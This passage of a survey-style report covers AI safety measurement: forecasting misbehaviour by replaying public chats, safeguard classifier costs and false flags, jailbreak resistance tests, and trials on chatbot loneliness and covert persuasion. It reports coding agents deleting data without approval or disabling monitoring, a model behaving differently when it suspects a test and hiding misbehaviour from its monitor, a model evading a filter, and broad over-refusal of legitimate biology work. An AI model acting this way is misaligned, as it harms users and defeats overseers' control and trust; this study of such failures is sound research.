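Outside auditors cannot use OpenAI's private records, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates differed from real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for guessing.

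*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat conversations as in real use. But across the six categories most closely related to agents, which include calculator hacking, prediction errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

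Auditors usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grading model, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Hiding the reasoning mattered much more for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit with invented scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical. The judge was an OpenAI model, though, and may have favoured its own family. Replacing it with a second OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but the two judges could share a bias. Sheahan and Carroll could check WildChat only against real use of OpenAI's models, so an auditor who applies it to Claude or Gemini does not know how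 large the error is. Other developers could fill this gap by publishing the same comparison for their own models.

### Failures too rare for the sample

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen 100 times a day. In its summary, OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

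The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, assuming that their audit detects every new behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. Statistical extrapolation can also help with rarer events. Neither method solves the problem if a failure depends on something only the new model can do, because the old conversations may never call for it. The sample may also contain too few dangerous users, since someone planning an attack has good reason not to share their data. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberately hostile tests alongside the simulation.

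### Later releases

OpenAI called the method "still experimental" in its system card for GPT-5.5 and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. The forecasts covered the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expected real rates to be lower. OpenAI later changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with real use. The method's final step, which makes a developer accountable for its forecasts, therefore failed for that release.

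The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. The rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent, while bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk. The simulation contained no calculator hacking, which is encouraging but weak evidence because of the earlier underestimate. The simulation had become more accurate by then. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own past conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

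The simulation also indicated that, as a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model. The simulation was useful because it correctly indicated that a serious problem was getting worse. However, it was not a pure forecast, since some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

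In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra may have behaved better when it suspected a test, but this does not seem to explain the whole difference, because it still had 57 percent fewer serious flags in tasks where neither model mentioned a possible test.

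Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed, and this explanation is harder to rule out. OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour in these tasks by having another model read the agent's reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning.

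## Tests of filters and other safeguards

OpenAI's simulations estimate how often a model misbehaves without external safeguards. In a deployed chatbot, filters and account checks stop some of the harm that the model would allow, but they also cost money and block some harmless requests.

### What each layer costs

Developers usually start with refusal training, in which a model learns from examples which requests to decline. It adds no delay and almost nothing to the cost of an answer, though a model that refuses too readily turns away honest users. Results can improve a lot between models. OpenAI reported that when testers tried to get forbidden help with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. But refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that further training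 on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals.

Safeguard classifiers run on every message, so their cost rises with use. OpenAI also monitors everything Astra does with tools for misaligned behaviour, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost". How much a classifier delays an answer depends on its design. One that reads the answer as the model writes it barely slows the user, but one that waits for the complete answer delays all of it.

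Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many messages, often after the model has replied. It can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over a week of innocent-looking questions, but the developer has to store the messages. For Claude Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic stores all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days. Mistakes are also worse for users, who may lose their accounts rather than a single answer.

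Identity checks can distinguish a hospital's security engineer from a criminal who asks the same question. But they take staff time, make honest users wait, exclude people without the right documents, and are hard to add quickly. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A rate limit, which caps how many messages an account can send, is much less burdensome. It slows attackers who need thousands of attempts, but also the few honest customers who send that many messages.

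### Why most flags are wrong

A detector can be right about 99 percent of messages and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. The share of flags that are right is:

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of messages that are concerning, s is the sensitivity (the share of concerning messages that the detector catches) and f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless messages that it flags). Suppose π is 0.05 percent, s is 99 percent and f is 1 percent. Out of a million messages, the detector catches 495 of the 500 concerning ones but also flags 9,995 of the 999,500 harmless ones. Fewer than 5 percent of these roughly 10,500 flags are correct. A billion messages would produce about 10.5 million flags, far more than people could read.

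A second check on the flagged messages helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, the second check is assumed to confirm 95 percent of the concerning messages it receives. It is also assumed to confirm 1 percent of the false alarms in the middle row and 20 percent in the last row, where both detectors tend to flag the same harmless messages.

| Per billion messages | Concerning messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
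|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 495,000 | 9,995,000 | 4.7% |
| Two checks with separate errors | 470,250 | 99,950 | 82% |
| Two checks with overlapping errors | 470,250 | 1,999,000 | 19% |

The extra check raises the number of missed cases from 5,000 to about 30,000. It is also not enough when the messages being sought are much rarer. If only one message in a million comes from someone planning an attack, two checks with independent errors catch about 940 of the 1,000 cases in a billion messages, but they also flag 100,000 harmless messages, so fewer than 1 percent of the flags are correct.

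Whether a low share of correct flags is acceptable depends on how the company responds to them. With one check there are about 20 false alarms for every real case, so acting on every flag makes sense only if the benefit of helping in one real case outweighs the harm of 20 mistakes. That is plausible if the chatbot only adds a crisis line number, but much less plausible if the company calls the police.

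### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Researchers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. The researchers then generate artificial conversations from the rules and train the classifiers on them. According to Anthropic, the original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent.

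In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested that version on 5,000 real conversations. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the model cost 23.7 percent more. At a billion conversations a day, the same increase would mean 3.8 million extra refusals daily.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper design, also from Anthropic. One classifier judges the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save money, it reads only exchanges that a simpler check finds suspicious. The average cost per exchange is then:

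c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ is the compute used by the simple check, c₂ is the compute used by the full check, and e is the share of exchanges sent on to the full check. In an intermediate version, the simple check was a small model that used about a third as much compute as the full check and sent on about 10 percent of exchanges, so the total was about 0.43 of the compute needed to fully check everything. The final version instead uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe uses almost no compute and sent on 5.5 percent of exchanges, which reduces the total to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the intermediate figure, in line with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

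Outside testers searched each version for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it worked on at least six of the questions and produced at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Version | Cost of safeguards, relative to the older design | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
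|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: question and answer judged separately | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Question and answer judged together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small model, then full check | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then full check | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

There is good evidence that the final version uses much less computation. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker, because the tests found so few serious jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues do not think this matters much.

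The refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, on which the final version recorded its decisions without enforcing them. Of every million exchanges, it sent about 55,000 to the full check and would have refused 500, or 0.05 percent. Some of those 500 were presumably real attempts to do harm, so the share wrongly refused would have been at most 0.05 percent. The original system refused 0.38 percent, but the redesign accounts for little of the improvement, since the older design in the table already refused only 0.073 percent.

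The testers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for either the intermediate or the final version. Experts outside the testing programme later found one for the intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort. When paid testers find no such jailbreak, this therefore shows that one is hard to find, but doesn't rule out that one exists. A successful jailbreak may also be of limited use, because it can make the model less capable. Two jailbreaks of the older design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent.

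### Blocking too much

These low refusal rates apply to filters for a narrow set of weapons questions. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers also covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They triggered in just under 5 percent of sessions. A session can include many messages, so this rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent of exchanges, but the wider coverage affected many more people. To reduce the harm from mistaken flags, Anthropic sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them.

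Hacking is hard to filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A company may hire someone to break into its own network, which is legal because the company gave permission, but a classifier often cannot verify that permission from the text. Anthropic therefore blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past the filter. Anthropic judged it minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws, but still trained a new classifier. It blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming.

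Anthropic blocked almost every biology question at launch, including people's questions about their own lab results. Two months later it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional researchers still could not use the model for much of their work. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Releasing earlier with a broad filter is reasonable for everyone except biologists, provided that the company narrows the filter afterwards.

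Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model's classifiers block much less defensive programming than Fable 5's did, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5. Fable 5.1's classifiers also caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test.

### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards by trying to break them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested, though the time needed varies widely. In two tests of biological safeguards, on models released six months apart, experts took 10 minutes to find one in the older model and more than 7 hours in the newer one. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

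In later tests, getting past safeguards also took hours or days. AISI's team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). SC Media reported that the team needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about software flaws, and about two days to get it to take harmful actions with several steps. The team did not get the model to complete a long attack in the time available. These times do not show a trend, because the topics and methods differed, and AISI warned against using the Fable 5 times to compare models.

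The nonprofit FAR.AI made a fairer comparison in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. An attacker could cover every field tested for $58 on Grok 4.5 and for less than $300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000. The estimates assume an attacker with little skill, so an expert could probably spend less.

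An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough, so strong filters on Claude do little to stop someone who can use Grok for the same purpose. The gap seems to come more from investment than from technology. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that resistance depends mostly on the effort and resources a developer puts in. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A developer with more capital can afford this more easily, but Grok's result suggests that capital alone does not lead a developer to invest in safeguards.

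### Warning signs across conversations

Most filters judge one conversation at a time, so they can miss the connection when someone mentions wanting to die on Monday and asks an ordinary-sounding question about medicines on Thursday. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries to connect such conversations (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, covering suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

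The base-rate formula shows why this could help. If 5 percent of the messages from people with an earlier warning sign are concerning, instead of 0.05 percent, about 84 percent of the same detector's flags are correct, up from fewer than 5 percent. The 5 percent rate of concerning messages is invented, but any reliable earlier sign raises the share of correct flags.

OpenAI tested the summaries on difficult conversations designed to resemble real emergencies. When the signs were spread over separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Related training improved the rates in long single conversations by 50 and 16 percent, respectively. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. The tests also did not measure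 whether the responses made anyone safer.

Errors in the summaries are a particular risk because a mistake in one conversation can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in the next. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about the effects on the few people whom a summary wrongly describes as dangerous.

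### What the tests miss

A determined attacker can continue for months after a tester's contract would have ended. A computer can make 198,000 attempts automatically, so a rate of one serious jailbreak in that many attempts still leaves a risk. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Classifiers therefore need to be combined with other safeguards, such as closing accounts. If a developer closes each account after 100 blocked attempts, an attacker who succeeds once in 198,000 attempts would need about 2,000 accounts. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer.

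Tests also cover long tasks poorly. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns with Fable 5, but the tasks were mostly simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. A real intrusion can take days and consist largely of steps that would look normal in an office. The model itself may also get around a filter while trying to finish its task. Anthropic found rare cases of this when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

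A filter that performs well in tests may not be running everywhere. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers checked none of the roughly 133 million exchanges on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 contractors had access, and many of the outside companies that vetted them could not have screened out a dangerous person. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. A routine count of the messages the classifiers checked would have revealed this problem, which expert testing of the classifiers would have missed.

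None of these results apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers and cheaply remove its trained refusals. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might restore the missing abilities. In July, AISI had found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a closed model's filters may hold back such abilities for only about that long.

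## Randomised trials of how chatbots affect their users

Researchers have to study users to learn whether months of ordinary chatbot conversations make people lonelier or change their opinions. Filters act only on what a model writes, and usage records alone can be misleading.

Lonely people may use chatbots more because they are lonely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, and 40 percent of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20 percent of the others. A third of the heavy users would then be lonely, compared with 16 percent of everyone else, even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness.

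Following the same people over time solves only part of this problem. 404 Media reported on a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and linked higher chatbot use with more loneliness, but moving to a new city could increase both. Participants also drop out of long studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of the companion service Character.AI with lower well-being, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey about a year later.

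In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to chatbots at random. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the chatbots they were assigned.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss a daily personal prompt, a daily impersonal prompt or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or "problematic" use.

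Across all groups, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence of an effect from chatbots, because every group used one and the time of year could explain both changes.

The comparisons between groups are more informative, and the differences were small. People who used either voice ended less lonely than those who typed, by at most 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 scale, and less dependent, by about 0.1 points or less on a 1-to-5 scale. Personal prompts led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than a free choice of subject. These results need some caution because they compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot. People used the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so someone who typed for six minutes was an unusually keen user. Comparing that person with an average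 voice user brings back some of the bias that random assignment had removed.

The best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But time spent was not randomised, and people whose month went badly could have talked to the chatbot longer for that reason. The preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voice and conversation topic, not time spent. Heavy use is also relative here, since the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum about 28.

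### Later trials of loneliness and dependence

Whether a chatbot seems to relieve loneliness depends a lot on when researchers measure it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants chatted daily for a week and felt less lonely straight after each chat. The analysis included only those who completed all seven days, which may have left out people who disliked the experience.

Trials that measured loneliness after several weeks have mostly found no benefit from chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who texted a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in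 which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

Small trials like these can easily miss a small effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly:

people in each group = 16 / d²

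With about 90 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people in each group, or fewer if researchers adjust for participants' earlier answers. A finding of "no effect" in a trial of 183 people is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or harm.

In the largest trial, the economic research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot could leave them feeling lonelier, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

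In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's warmth affects its users. They altered the internal activity of an open-weight model to make five versions, from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to emotional health or to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection.

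Warmth increased attachment. People with a warm version were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were more interested in AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who missed the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. The pattern is not a diagnosis, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many users are addicted. But moderately warm versions created the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level of warmth.

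Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by taking AI away from people who already used it. They paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day, and enforced this by blocking more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. Their emotional state and time spent working did not change detectably.

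Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so these results suggest that a chatbot can displace human contact without acting as a companion. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the AI. But participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI in exchange for payment, which probably excluded the people who depended on it most.

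The trial also casts some doubt on the focus on heavy users. People who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, but people with older accounts did.

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would be hard to notice in one person, but it could matter across a population. If using chatbots raised everyone's loneliness by that much, and scores followed a bell curve, the share of people at least two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3 to 2.9 percent. Among 100 million users, that would be about 600,000 more very lonely people. This calculation relies on the strong assumption that everyone's loneliness rises equally, which the trials have not established.

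### Persuasion in paid conversations

The effects on opinion are much larger, at least in conversations meant to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

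| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

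The AI also drew larger donations than human canvassers in another experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers asked again, a median of ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that long political conversations are hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to have them.

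### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot on existing models and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for a month before the trial began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used the chatbot without this instruction, and a third did the same but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

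Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for a single open conversation. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason for the gap is that the covert arguments were rare. The subject came up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of its members never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. Rarity does not fully explain the gap, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. The covert mentions were also short, with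 a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but they could be measuring the covert effect weeks after the last covert argument. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. That is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect, and these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

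### What a one-point shift would mean

If 40 million of the 100 million voters in a referendum use a chatbot that secretly favours one side, a rise in support of one percentage point among them means that 400,000 people change sides. That side's share of the vote rises by 0.4 points and the gap between the sides changes by 0.8 points, which could decide a close vote. Canvassers for rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, whereas a hidden instruction can push all of a chatbot's users the same way at once.

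However, multiplying this trial's one-point effect by the number of users gives an unreliable estimate. The margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the 400,000 could be anything from 640,000 votes lost to almost 1.5 million gained. The chatbot also argued for basic income to its opponents and against it to its supporters, so the one point measures how far people moved away from their starting positions. A company promoting one side would have less to gain from users who already agreed with it.

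If a rival chatbot with equal reach and skill pushed the other way, the expected net effect would be zero. The result also cannot be multiplied by the number of weeks, because the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. If, after the company stopped, the effect faded as quickly as in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, fewer than 60,000 of the 400,000 people would still hold their new view ten months later.

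Users may also stop using the chatbot. Those in the covert group were more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations, although they sent about as many messages as the others during the trial. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people per conversation but lose more users. However, Velez and colleagues used only a restrained written instruction, and a developer could train a model specifically to persuade.

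### Which product changes researchers have tested

The most direct evidence is for making chatbots' replies less flattering. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral AI. They did not spend less time with others, but they became almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family.

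Neutral replies therefore seem a little better for users but may be worse for business. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this commercial disadvantage would shrink over time. Their warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer that relies on users' first impressions would overestimate how many users a cooler chatbot would lose.

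Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and it made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health. However, *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

Break reminders have much weaker support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the idea came out of the OpenAI and MIT trial and that OpenAI set it aside for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT*. There appears to be no published trial of the reminders. The case for them rests on the correlation between heavy use and loneliness, but if loneliness causes the heavy use, cutting a session short may not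 help.

Lawmakers have also acted ahead of the evidence. New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not human, and California has a narrower rule focused on minors. Researchers writing for MSUToday (2026) warn that strong evidence for such reminders is lacking. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper arguing that the reminders could add to the distress of isolated people. An opinion paper cannot show that the reminders do harm either, so there is reason to test them in a trial.

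No published trial seems to have tested limits for minors either, and results from adults are a poor guide because teenagers may respond differently. Researchers would need parents' consent and a way to step in if a participant was in danger.

Academic trials are too small to study the rarest and worst outcomes. If two users in 10,000 have a severe crisis in a given month, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to show that a product change halves that rate. Only a large developer could easily run such a trial. It could introduce a safeguard to users in random order and compare those who have it with those still waiting.

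## What usage data from deployed systems show

A developer's usage data cover everyone who uses the product, including the few people in crisis whom a trial would miss. The data can show how common a sign of trouble is and whether it is becoming more common, but they usually can't show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

### How developers measure rare harms

Measurement starts with a written definition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to sensitive subjects, which set out the signs to look for and the qualities of good and bad replies. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming so attached to the chatbot that their relationships, well-being or obligations suffer. Automated systems search real conversations for these signs, and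 outside clinicians review the definitions and grade some of the model's replies.

A team can only count the harms it has defined. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and influence operations and missed the scale of disturbing conversations. One of the first signs of these conversations was a series of puzzling emails from users to the company's leaders.

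Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns that nobody has defined in advance, without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its four steps in *Clio*:

1. A model notes a few properties of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups similar conversations together.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out personal details, and the system drops groups with too few users.
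4. A model arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Clio was 94 percent accurate at recovering the mix of topics in almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless by itself.

The third step protects privacy but can hide rare harms. If the system drops any group with fewer than 100 users, a dangerous pattern that occurs once in 20,000 conversations would not appear in a summary of a million conversations, because the sample would contain only about 50 cases. Staff can partly avoid this by running the tool only on conversations that a classifier has already flagged, where the pattern is more common, but then they depend on the classifier again.

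### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI published its first mental health estimates in October 2025. The table converts them into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users at that time, the figure given in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
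| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million and 3 million. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

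OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change these numbers a lot. The earlier base-rate arithmetic showed why most flags for a rare event can be wrong, and the same problem affects estimates of how common the event is. If a detector catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then:

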